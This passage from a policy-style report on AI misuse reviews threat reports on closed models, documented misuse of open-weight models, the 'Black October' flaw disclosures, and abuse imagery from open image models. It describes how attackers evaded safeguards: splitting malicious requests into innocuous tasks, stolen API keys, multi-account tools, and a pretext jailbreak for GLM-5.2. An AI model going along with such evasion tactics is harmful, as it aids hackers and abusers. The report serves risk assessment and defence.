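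Anthropic could reconstruct the 2025 campaign, ban the accounts and warn others because the attackers' requests passed through its computers. It also learned of research projects that the participants had tried to hide. If the attackers had run downloaded weights on their own hardware, investigators would have had to rely on evidence from the victims' networks.

Stronger safeguards may also have kept attackers away from the best closed models. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the period its September report covers, apart from one case of distillation. However, Fable 5 had been available for less than three months by the end of August, and investigators need time to discover misuse. The lack of other cases is encouraging but weak evidence that the safeguards stop capable attackers.

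### Banned users who return or switch models

Banned users can return quickly. The operator of the virus research platform regained access within days of Anthropic's bans in May and was using new identities within weeks. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool of accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier disruption.

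Some attackers prepare for bans. Google observed a Chinese-linked espionage group using software that combines several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, so losing one account hardly matters. Stolen keys hide an attacker even better because the attacker's requests look like those of the real customer. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and one of the ShinyHunters affiliates used a single victim's key for about three weeks. SecurityBrief reported that an attacker broke into a company's cloud account and switched on AI services there, leaving the company to pay for the computing.

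Attackers also move to models that refuse less. The virus research platform began using more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would reject, and its developer used Claude to write much of the code for this. According to Anthropic, Z.AI's staff gave up trying to distil Fable's hacking skills and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because those models had weaker safeguards. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation.

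Switching models can still reduce the harm if the replacement is less capable. A researcher who was planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

The effect on an estimate depends on how many banned users find a substitute. In the worked example, 50 of the 1,000 attackers get past the closed model's safeguards, which leads to 0.05 expected events a year. Suppose monitoring catches 30 of them before they can attack:

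| What the 30 banned attackers do | Expected events per year |
|---|---|
| All give up | 0.02 |
| Half return or find an equally good model | 0.035 |
| Half switch to a model that gives them half the chance of success | 0.028 |
| All return or find an equally good model | 0.05 |

An estimate of misuse risk that counts every ban as a prevented attack is too low if even a few of the banned users return. No developer has published the share who do, and it would be hard to measure because a user who returns undetected looks like a new customer.

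### Misuse that nobody detected

The number of attackers that developers miss is also unknown, and several cases suggest ways to avoid detection. Claude refused nine of an Iranian hacker's ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less well when the hacker split the same work into small, ordinary-looking programming tasks. Other users reached Claude through services with zero data retention, where the provider doesn't store customers' conversations. This leaves investigators much less to examine when they suspect misuse.

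A developer may not be able to tell what a user intends even after reading the conversation. One customer of a covert reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application for research on poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The classifiers didn't block it because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Anthropic later searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses.

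In May 2026, Google discovered that criminals were planning to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a widely used administration tool. The attack code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, which convinced Google that an AI model had helped write it. Google didn't think the model was Gemini and did not identify it. If it was another company's closed model, that company may have missed the misuse. Google, which had found the code without monitoring the user's account, told the software's maker about the flaw and may have prevented the attack.

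Published cases set a minimum for the amount of misuse, but an analyst can't tell from them what share of attackers developers catch. The cases developers find may also be unrepresentative, because careless or very active users are probably easier to detect than patient ones who ask for little and hide their purpose.

### Developers' interest in what they report

Developers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its September cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. Dramatic cases can make a model look powerful, and cases that end in a ban make its developer look vigilant. They also support the argument for keeping weights closed, which benefits companies that sell access to closed models. Anthropic's distillation accusations are against its competitors. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which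 announced the company's November threat report, also promotes a Google security product.

A developer also has reasons to play down misuse. Customers and regulators may blame it for an attack, and failing to notice one for months would be embarrassing. The motives to exaggerate misuse and to play it down could distort the reports in opposite directions, for example by making attackers seem more capable than they were and the developer's response seem more effective than it was.

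Outsiders can seldom check the details because only the developer has the conversations. The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified" and that the media repeat them uncritically. This is a fair objection to figures such as Anthropic's estimate that Claude carried out 80–90% of the espionage campaign. The objection is weaker where other evidence exists. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft published its own account of the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that the Russian-speaking group used to deliver malware. Microsoft's account supports Anthropic's description of the method, but not its estimate of how much Claude contributed.

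## Observed misuse of open-weight language models

When attackers run downloaded weights on their own machines, no developer can watch or publish a threat report about them. The public learns of this misuse from security companies, journalists and academics, who usually have only the traces an attacker left behind. This record is much sparser than the one for closed models, and it mixes real attacks with laboratory prototypes and sales claims.

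The table grades each case. "Confirmed" means that investigators found real use outside a laboratory test and identified the open-weight model involved. A demonstration is researchers' own work, and an advertisement is an unverified claim by a seller or user.

| Model and year of release | Reported misuse | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 2021 | WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals | Advertisement |
| Llama, 2023 | Chinese military chatbot | Confirmed as a research project, not in the field |
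| Llama 2, 2023 | Criminal services using a version without refusals | Confirmed |
| Mixtral, 2023 | A later chatbot sold under the WormGPT name | Confirmed as a product, victims unknown |
| Llama 3, 2024 | Russian network of fake news sites | Confirmed |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 2024 | Malware sent to Ukrainian officials | Confirmed |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Keylogger and simple ransomware | Demonstration |
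| DeepSeek, version unknown | Break-ins at more than 600 firewalls | Confirmed, together with Claude |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | PromptLock ransomware | Demonstration |
| GLM-5.2, 2026 | Hacking help discussed on criminal forums | Advertisement |
| GLM-5.3, 2026 | Attacks on Firefox | Demonstration |

### 2023: Llama, Llama 2 and criminal chatbots

Meta gave approved researchers access to Llama in February 2023, and the weights leaked soon afterwards. Meta released Llama 2 in July. That month the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a subscription chatbot that its seller promoted as having no ethical limits. SlashNext got it to write a persuasive email pressing an employee to pay a fake invoice. The seller said WormGPT ran on GPT-J, a small open-weight model from 2021.

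Many imitators followed, and a good number had no model of their own. The security company Trend Micro found that several passed customers' requests to a closed model together with a jailbreak. Lin, Cui and colleagues, mostly at Indiana University, examined 212 malicious services in 2024 and found that they used OpenAI's models more often than any other company's, though some used a version of Llama 2 without refusals. In 2025 Cato Networks, another security company, extracted the hidden instructions of two newer chatbots sold as WormGPT. One was a resold version of Grok, xAI's closed model, and the other ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral.

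An analyst who counts every criminal chatbot as misuse of open weights will therefore count too many.

The best-known military case also involves an early Llama model. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a 13-billion-weight version into a chatbot for military questions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and *Beyond the Binary* cites the case as a sign that such terms can do little to restrict use. But the evidence was a research paper that didn't establish that any unit used the chatbot, and the model was already old.

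### 2024: Llama 3 and Qwen

The clearest example of an operation running its own copies of a model is a Russian propaganda network that the security company Recorded Future calls CopyCop. In 2024 the network was using OpenAI's models to rewrite news articles. Recorded Future reported that by September 2025 it had switched to versions of Llama 3 that don't refuse requests, running on its own servers, and had set up at least 200 new fake news sites since March. The case is good evidence that banned or wary users move to open weights, but not that the propaganda persuaded anyone.

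Ukraine's computer emergency team found the first well-documented malware that called an open-weight model during a real operation. In July 2025, officials received emails carrying a program known as LAMEHUG, which the team linked with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group of Russian military intelligence. The program sent written instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model from Alibaba, and ran the Windows commands the model returned, which gathered information about the computer and copied documents.

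Any competent programmer could have written the commands that Qwen generated for LAMEHUG directly into the malware, so Qwen added little skill. Generating them afresh may make the program harder for security software to recognise. Qwen's weights were open, but LAMEHUG used the model through Hugging Face's online service rather than a private copy, so a company could still have cut off its access.

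### 2025: DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss

Within weeks of DeepSeek R1's release in January 2025, the security company Check Point reported forum posts in which criminals described using DeepSeek and Qwen for malware and spam. In March, Tenable, which sells security software, got R1 to write a keylogger (a program that records what someone types) and simple ransomware. Tenable's staff had to correct the code by hand before it worked, which a novice might not have managed.

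The Chinese military appears to have adopted DeepSeek's models faster than it adopted Llama. Reuters found about a dozen army procurement notices from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek. DeepSeek's licence doesn't forbid this use, so whether it counts as misuse depends on the reader's view of the Chinese army. The notices also describe what the army wanted to buy, which may differ from what it got.

In February 2026, Amazon reported a more serious criminal case, in which a Russian-speaking hacker of limited skill used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, devices that guard the edge of a company's network, in about 55 countries. The hacker looked for firewalls with weak passwords and didn't need a new software flaw. An independent researcher examined a server that the hacker had left open to the internet and found that the hacker had used DeepSeek to draw up attack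 plans and Claude to help with the intrusions. The use of DeepSeek might never have become known if the hacker had secured the server.

In August 2025, three weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss, the security company ESET reported finding PromptLock, which it called the first AI-powered ransomware. PromptLock used the smaller gpt-oss model to write scripts that searched and encrypted files. Researchers at New York University soon explained that it was their prototype, which they had uploaded to a malware-scanning site during testing. ESET had the program and knew which model it used, but could not tell at first that it came from researchers rather than criminals.

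### Exposed servers

Some people who run open-weight models leave them open to strangers on the internet. SentinelOne and Censys, two security companies, spent 293 days scanning for exposed computers running Ollama, a popular program for running models at home or at work. In January 2026 they reported finding about 175,000 in 130 countries. Nearly half offered models that could operate other software as well as write text. On 201 of the machines, the model had standing instructions to drop its safeguards.

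That is about one machine in 870, but the scan could detect disabled safeguards only where the owner had written an instruction to switch them off. It would miss a model whose safeguards had been removed by altering its weights. It also could not include machines behind a firewall, where a careful attacker would keep such a model. The scan didn't establish what anybody used the 201 machines for, and some probably belong to hobbyists who dislike refusals.

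A criminal can use one of the other exposed machines without paying, registering or owning any hardware. An investigator who traced the requests would find the machine's innocent owner.

### 2026: forum talk about GLM-5.2

Hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2 soon after Z.AI released it in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. One method was to tell the model, "I want to protect my company from brute-force attacks". Some users got instructions for bypassing the model's limits from the model itself. Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon said that criminals who used to buy malicious chatbots or stolen API keys could now build their own substitute from GLM-5.2.

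These posts show interest but don't establish that anyone completed an attack. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who described the forums to Axios, also said that much of the AI-made malware researchers had seen in real use was not "that good" at the time. Baker thought most criminals wanted to use AI on a large scale but lacked the skill.

### Black October

On 21 and 22 October 2026, so many serious software flaws and break-ins became public that people began to speak of "Black October". The details do not fit well with the view that this was the harm opponents of open release had predicted. It looked that way because the wave came less than two months after GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download.

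| Incident | Who found or caused it | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell, two flaws in the PHP language | Security researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, both closed |
| GitLab flaw present since 2014 | A security researcher | None named |
| Trivial keys at eMudhra, an Indian certificate company | A researcher | Claude, by the researcher's account |
| ConnectWise break-ins | Hackers aligned with the Chinese state | An AI agent tool; open weights not established |
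| Tampered updates of AOMEI Backupper | Unnamed attackers, April to July | None named |

PHP2Shell caused the most alarm because PHP runs about 70% of websites and the two flaws let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with GPT-5.6 Sol, during an OpenAI-funded audit. Wiz, Google's security company, independently found both some weeks later with GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of preparation with PHP's maintainers and other companies before the disclosure. Calif played down the role of AI because it had used models that any customer could get and thought that knowing PHP's history had mattered more.

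AI's contribution may have been to show that a known flaw was dangerous. According to *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026), a human audit had reported one of the two flaws in 2024, but PHP's developers set it aside because nobody could work out how to exploit it.

Attackers had a chance to use PHP2Shell because news of the flaws leaked before the patch was ready. The PHP Foundation blamed Calif for a video of the exploit and the company Chainguard for publishing fixes six hours early. Silcock, a developer who disclaims security expertise, writes that attacks had begun by the time the patch came out. Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), an AI-written summary of a newsletter, mentions critics who saw no proof of large-scale exploitation. The two accounts can both be right, but neither establishes which models the attackers used, if any.

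The GitLab flaw has a similar history. *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a researcher known as joaxcar found it, and that it was the fourth such flaw in the same component within a month. GitLab, whose software many companies use to store and manage code, had seen no sign of attacks when it published the fix. Someone later tried to break into the GitLab server of Alpine Linux, an operating system project, according to *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026). Alpine rebuilt the server and discovered that upgrading GitLab had not fixed its separate copy of Ruby, the programming language that contained the flaw.

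Much of the wave was therefore news of flaws, not attacks. According to Le Fil IA, Joshua Achiam counted about 16 major incidents, only four of which had happened that week. The same summary reports about 15,000 newly catalogued flaws a month, up from 4,000 in April. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) cautions that such a rise doesn't mean successful attacks have grown at the same rate. Defenders were searching harder. Fasano and colleagues report that participants in Project Glasswing alone had found more than 10,000 flaws with Claude Mythos Preview.

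AI played a large part in the attack on ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. Microsoft concluded that a group it calls Storm-0940 had taken over the identities of several ConnectWise cloud applications and used them to reach customers. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group tried to enter the Microsoft 365 systems of more than 2,250 organisations, making 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. Most attempts failed. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that when attempts succeeded, the hackers sometimes had privileged access within three hours.

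Storm-0940 used ARTEX, a tool that directs an AI model through each stage of a break-in. IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026) describes ARTEX as open source and says it had already appeared in breaches at South Korean financial institutions. "Open source" here refers to the tool's code. The model it directs could be open or closed, so the use of ARTEX does not by itself show misuse of an open-weight model. People also remained involved. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* found that its own data fitted scripted software steered by a human operator.

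There is no public evidence that an attacker used GLM-5.3 or another open-weight model in any of the five incidents. But Black October made such models more useful to attackers, because each new fix is the kind of clue that GLM-5.3 had used against Firefox.

### Lambert's prediction and its revision

Black October seemed to test a prediction made by Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects. In April, Lambert conceded in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that the danger to computer systems was far more tangible than the biological risks people once attributed to GPT-4. In early October, he pointed to how little had visibly changed since GLM-5.3's release and argued that an open Mythos would have brought "an acceleration" of existing trouble, not a new order of risk. He wrote that people who warned of crippling attacks had made a testable prediction and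 were "set up to be wrong".

In the reconsideration on 30 October, Lambert kept the main argument but gave more credit to people who had soberly forecast a period of instability. As an example of exaggeration, Lambert quoted the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster".

Black October is weak evidence against Lambert's original view, because the models that researchers named were closed and defenders were using them. It doesn't confirm that view either, because Lambert looked for public evidence of change, which private use of downloaded weights seldom produces. A better test would compare total damage, such as stolen data, ransom payments and hours of disrupted service, before and after the release, because this doesn't require anyone to identify the model. But those totals take months to collect,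 and closed models, better reporting and ordinary crime also affect them, so even a clear rise would not settle whether the release was the cause.

### Why so few cases come to light

Without a model developer's records, an investigator at the victim's company may find login attempts, commands and perhaps a malicious program, but these look much the same whether the attacker used GLM-5.3, Claude or no AI. Google was confident that AI had helped write one attack in May 2026, but it didn't identify the model.

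In several confirmed cases, investigators could identify an open-weight model because of a mistake or a weakness in the attacker's design. LAMEHUG contained the name of the model it called, the FortiGate hacker left a server open, and the Mixtral chatbot output its instructions. A skilled group running a model on private hardware, with no reference to it in the malware, would leave none of this evidence. The known cases are therefore skewed towards careless attackers and those who reached the model through somebody else's service.

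Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers run 100 campaigns with closed models and 100 with downloaded weights. Developers detect and publish 20% of the campaigns on their own models, and investigators identify the model in 2% of the open-weight campaigns. The public record then contains 20 closed-model cases and two open-weight cases, although attackers used both equally. Some of the difference in the actual record surely reflects preference, since attackers have gone to great trouble to get closed models, but nobody can say how much.

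The record can also overstate misuse. Security companies get attention for discovering a new kind of threat, as ESET did with PromptLock, and sellers of criminal chatbots exaggerate what they offer. These errors mostly inflate the number of minor cases. They do little to offset the serious cases missing from the record, which the most careful attackers have the best chance of hiding.

### What the lack of a catastrophe can show

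As of early December 2026, no catastrophe is known to have resulted from the misuse of an open-weight model. An attack that killed very many people or shut down a country's electricity would be hard to miss, unlike a quiet intrusion, although its link to a model might stay hidden. The lack of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence that no such catastrophe has happened. *Beyond the Binary* warned in 2025 against treating the absence of catastrophe as evidence of safety. How far that warning holds depends on what each year's models could do.

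Llama 2 and the first Llama 3 models were weaker than GPT-4, which had given biologists little help in OpenAI's trial. In 2025, gpt-oss still failed at simulated network attacks without hints. People who think open release is dangerous and people who think it is safe would both have expected these models to cause no catastrophe, so three years without one hardly help to decide between the two views. The lack of a catastrophe is evidence against predictions that the models of 2023 would cause one.

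For hacking, the informative period begins with GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for little more than three months. In the worked example, an open model led to 1.0 expected events a year and a strongly protected closed one to 0.05. If events occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none is:

| Time without a catastrophe | If the true rate is 1.0 a year | If the true rate is 0.05 a year |
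|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 78% | 99% |
| 1 year | 37% | 95% |
| 3 years | 5% | 86% |

An analyst who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would give the higher one a 44% chance after three quiet months, 28% after a quiet year, and 5% after three quiet years. These figures overstate how much the quiet months count against the higher rate, because attackers need time to prepare. For example, a biological project started in September would probably not be finished by December.

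Three months without a catastrophe are enough to reject the most extreme forecasts. If GLM-5.3 caused one catastrophe a month on average, the chance of seeing none in that time would be only about 5%. But even ten years without one wouldn't show whether the rate is one per century or one per thousand years, since that outcome would be likely at either rate. The difference matters a great deal when a single event could kill millions.

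Failed attempts could give earlier warning. If developers of closed models catch several groups trying to build a weapon, they learn something about how many people try, even if nobody succeeds. Nobody collects data on failed attempts by people who run downloaded weights at home. Anyone estimating the risk from open weights therefore has to infer the number of attackers from closed-model cases and crimes committed without AI, and their chance of success from tests of what the models can do.

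## Image-generation weights and abuse imagery

Image generation is the only field in which large, documented harm followed the release of a model's weights. The harm is mainly nonconsensual sexual images of real people and child sexual abuse imagery. It is the best record of what happens when many people want to misuse a model that its developer can't withdraw, although it is not catastrophic misuse.

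### The release of Stable Diffusion

In 2022 two companies released models that could turn a written description into a realistic picture. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 came first, in April, and OpenAI kept its weights private. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* by Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), OpenAI filtered sexual material out of the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrities' names, checked the finished images and suspended suspicious users. Researchers later got some sexual content past these measures, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make intimate images of particular people.

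Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights in August. It supplied a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual images, but anyone who downloaded the model could switch the filter off, and the company had no practical way to enforce its terms. The training data contained a substantial amount of pornography, and Stability AI did not publicly report testing the model for this kind of misuse.

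Early misuse mostly targeted celebrities. Within months, other people published versions of the weights altered for sexual content, along with software that made them easy to use, and anyone with a few photos online could become a target. Dozens of "nudify" apps that require no technical skill followed. The research company Graphika found that 34 services offering such images had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023.

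Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 differed in their training data as well as in whether their weights were released, so the contrast between them may not be due to open release alone. Better-filtered training data would have made Stable Diffusion less useful to abusers even with open weights, and closed weights would have allowed its developer to keep the safety filter on. Kamachee and colleagues blame the combination of pornographic training data, open weights and weak safeguards.

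Demand also existed before 2022. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models considerable in this field, but they mention an earlier Telegram bot that people had used to make over 100,000 sexualised images of women. The newer models were more flexible and produced more realistic images, and *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) calls the arrival of open image models "a significant step-change" in misuse.

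### Counts of child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity with legal permission to examine child abuse imagery, began monitoring AI-generated material in early 2023. That year it found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to a single dark web forum in one month, according to World Childhood Foundation's page *Internet Watch Foundation*. IWF analysts assessed 11,108 of them. Munoz Aroca (2023), in *Global collaboration needed as thousands of AI-generated child sexual abuse images emerge*, reports that 2,978 broke UK law and 2,562 of those were realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs of real abuse.

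The later Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) figures below come from the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) and *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), and from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). Kamachee and colleagues give the American figures, which are from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
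|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the IWF with realistic AI imagery | – | 193 | 491 |
| Realistic AI images and videos confirmed by the IWF | – | About 7,000 | 8,029 |
| AI videos identified by the IWF | – | 13 | 3,443 |
| American reports involving generative AI | 4,700 | 67,000 | – |

The size of the increase depends on the measure. Between 2024 and 2025, reports to the IWF rose by 154% and confirmed items by 14%, while the number of videos grew about 265-fold from a very small base. If both yearly totals include videos, the number of still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600. Offenders may have moved from images to video as video models improved.

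These figures don't measure how much abuse imagery exists, because analysts can't count what offenders keep on their own devices or share through encrypted services. A rise may also partly reflect more searching or reporting. The American figures include other kinds of exploitation, such as AI-written guides to grooming children. AI-generated material is still a fairly small share of everything the IWF handles.

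The evidence about which tools offenders use is more direct. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) calls open models their "tool of choice", and Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models are the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse imagery. IWF analysts found 202 custom models on one dark web forum in December 2025. Some reproduced the likeness of children in existing abuse images, so survivors who are now adults can be victimized again.

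Some of these forums advise against cloud-based models such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and ban users who try to make abuse imagery with them, because members fear that a company could trace them. The hackers in the developers' threat reports, however, went to great trouble to use closed models. This is probably because hackers gain a lot from a better model, whereas the offenders on these forums already find open image models good enough and care more about secrecy. Monitoring by a closed model's developer can therefore deter people even when the model's filters are weak, but if a good enough open model is available, it only pushes them towards open weights.

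### Abuse images in the training data

Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION-5B, a public dataset that indexed about 5.8 billion images from the web. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the dataset. Earlier that year, *Generative ML and CSAM*, a joint report by Thiel's team and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, had warned about abuse imagery from open models.

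Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers identified suspected images without looking at them, mainly by using software that compares an image's digital fingerprint with databases of known abuse material. A Canadian child-protection centre then confirmed matches where possible. Hendrix (2023) reports more than 1,000 verified images. The true number was probably higher, because fingerprint matching can't detect abuse images that nobody has reported before.

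It is unclear how much these images affected the models. The verified ones made up roughly one in every 5.8 million images in the dataset, which contained far more pornography of other kinds. The Stanford group thought the abuse images probably influenced what the models could produce, according to Fortune (2023), but it could not measure the effect by searching the dataset. Even if removing them would have changed the models little, their presence shows that nobody had adequately checked the data before developers trained on it.

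LAION, the nonprofit behind the dataset, took it down after the report. This did not affect models already trained on it or copies others had saved. The Stanford group also pointed out that no central organisation hosts the images, which makes such a dataset hard to clean.

### Downloadable deepfake models

A deepfake is a synthetic but realistic image or video of a real person. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied image models that people had altered to depict particular individuals. They searched two large repositories, Hugging Face and Civitai, and examined the models' names, tags and descriptions without generating any images.

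The 2025 paper "Deepfakes on Demand" identified nearly 35,000 downloadable image-generation models made to depict specific real people, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. Of 2,000 models examined more closely, 96% depicted women. The targets ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

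Downloads are an imperfect measure of harm, because one person may use a downloaded model to make many images and another may never use it. Many models in the study had tags or descriptions indicating that they were for sexual images, but some had other purposes. The study also covered only public repositories, and people who make illegal material have good reason to share their models elsewhere.

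Both repositories already prohibited this use. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt published *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* on 7 May 2025, and Civitai announced later that month that it would remove all models depicting real people. According to an update to the paper, the policy covered all 35,000 models in the study. By then the models had been spreading for two and a half years. Kamachee and colleagues later found a website that archives Civitai material specifically to get around Civitai's moderation.

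A repository's ban can still reduce harm, because many casual users will not look for a hidden copy. Kapoor and colleagues recommended this kind of measure in 2024. They thought it was generally infeasible to stop the underlying image models from spreading, but feasible to crack down on versions tailored for abuse.

### Why filtering later versions did not recall the first

Stability AI filtered the training data of later versions of Stable Diffusion more strictly, which made them less useful for sexual content, but users could keep using the earlier versions. Around January 2025, the early version 1.5 still had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, according to Hawkins and colleagues. Most of those users may have had harmless purposes, but the figure shows that an old version can remain popular long after its developer has replaced it.

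An old image model also stays useful to an abuser. Once it is good enough, its lag behind closed models matters little. A hacking model becomes less useful as defenders fix the flaws it can find, but no similar fix can stop a person's photograph from working as source material. The number of years for which a copy makes a difference, a term in the equation for uncontrolled weights, is therefore unusually large for image models.

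Other developers can also undo the effect of one company's caution. Hawkins and colleagues found that people made deepfake models at a faster rate after Black Forest Labs released Flux, a newer open-weight image model, in August 2024.

The same pattern is appearing in video. Kamachee and colleagues searched online communities in late 2025 and found that a few open-weight video models accounted for most of the models and videos with sexual content. They assumed that sexual content in general is a fair guide to non-consensual content, which they could not check directly. The timing does fit the jump in AI abuse videos that the IWF recorded in 2025. Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers who still release capable video models without filtering or safeguards contribute to foreseeable harm, because they had the example of Stable Diffusion to learn from.

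### What lawmakers did

Lawmakers can't recall the weights, so they have mostly targeted people who make, share or sell the tools and images. In February 2025 the UK government announced an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce child abuse imagery. The bill containing the offence was close to becoming law in March 2026. The government also moved to let authorised bodies such as the IWF test whether models can produce this imagery, which could reveal a problem before a developer publishes the weights.

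The United States had no federal law explicitly banning such tools at that time, according to the IWF. Prosecutors could charge people who produced AI abuse imagery, but one district court had ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of it.

A European Union ban on nudification tools and on AI systems that generate child abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, the ban covers systems marketed for these purposes, people who use systems for them, and systems marketed without reasonable safety measures to prevent such use. The last category could affect developers of general image models. How much the ban changes open releases may depend on whether a filter that users can switch off counts as a reasonable measure.

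### Grok, a closed model with weak limits

xAI's chatbot Grok is a closed system, and its developer could have blocked the images that it produced around the start of 2026. Grok has a public account on the social network X, which xAI owns. Users could post a photo of a real person, ask the account to undress them or put them in a bikini, and get the altered picture as a public reply.

Image requests to Grok soared after Elon Musk, who controls xAI, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini on 31 December. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. It conservatively estimates that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

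The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were about 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children, including more than 23,000 of children. Its random sample of 20,000 images included only 101 sexualised images of children, so chance alone could move the estimate for children down to about 19,000 or up to about 28,000. The group also counted images of people in underwear or swimwear, so its total is not comparable with the IWF's counts of criminal imagery. Even the lower estimate for women is far larger than the 43,000 videos that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted at its peak in 2023.

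On 8 January, X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later, it blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, including for paying users, as Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported. But Grok still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found such material still on the platform.

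xAI seems to have invested little in prevention. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. EU law requires X to assess the risks its services create, but none of its three annual reports assessed Grok. The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026.

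When a model is closed, its developer can still act against misuse, and others can pressure it to do so. In July, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). A court could not usefully order Stability AI to add a filter to copies of Stable Diffusion on other people's computers.

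An estimate for a closed model should therefore include the chance that its developer doesn't use the controls it has. In the worked example, safeguards that stop 95% of attackers keep the expected number of events at 0.05 a year. If the developer dropped them for one month, that year's number would rise to about 0.13. Commercial pressure or a change of management could cause such a lapse, and earlier red-team tests would not predict it.

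### How far the precedent applies

Abuse imagery has three features that made harm from open weights both likely and easy to see. The model's output is itself the harm, many people want it, and they need no laboratory or further skill to produce it. Cyberattacks share some of these features and biological weapons share almost none:

| Feature | Abuse imagery | Cyberattack | Biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
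| The output is itself the harm | Yes | Partly, when the model carries out the attack | No |
| Many people want it | Yes | Yes for theft and extortion, probably few for catastrophic attacks | Probably very few |
| No laboratory or further skill needed | Yes | No laboratory, and less skill than before | No |

An exploit harms nobody until someone uses it against a target, and a model that can operate other software can carry out that step too. GLM-5.3 worked almost unaided in the Firefox tests. Ordinary cybercrime, such as stealing passwords or extorting small companies, is therefore becoming more like the misuse of image-generation weights. Criminals have a steady motive, and better models are removing the need for skill. An attack that disables a country's electricity supply is less similar, because it takes much more planning and far fewer people want to do it. Cyber defence also differs,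 because a software maker can fix a flaw for every user.

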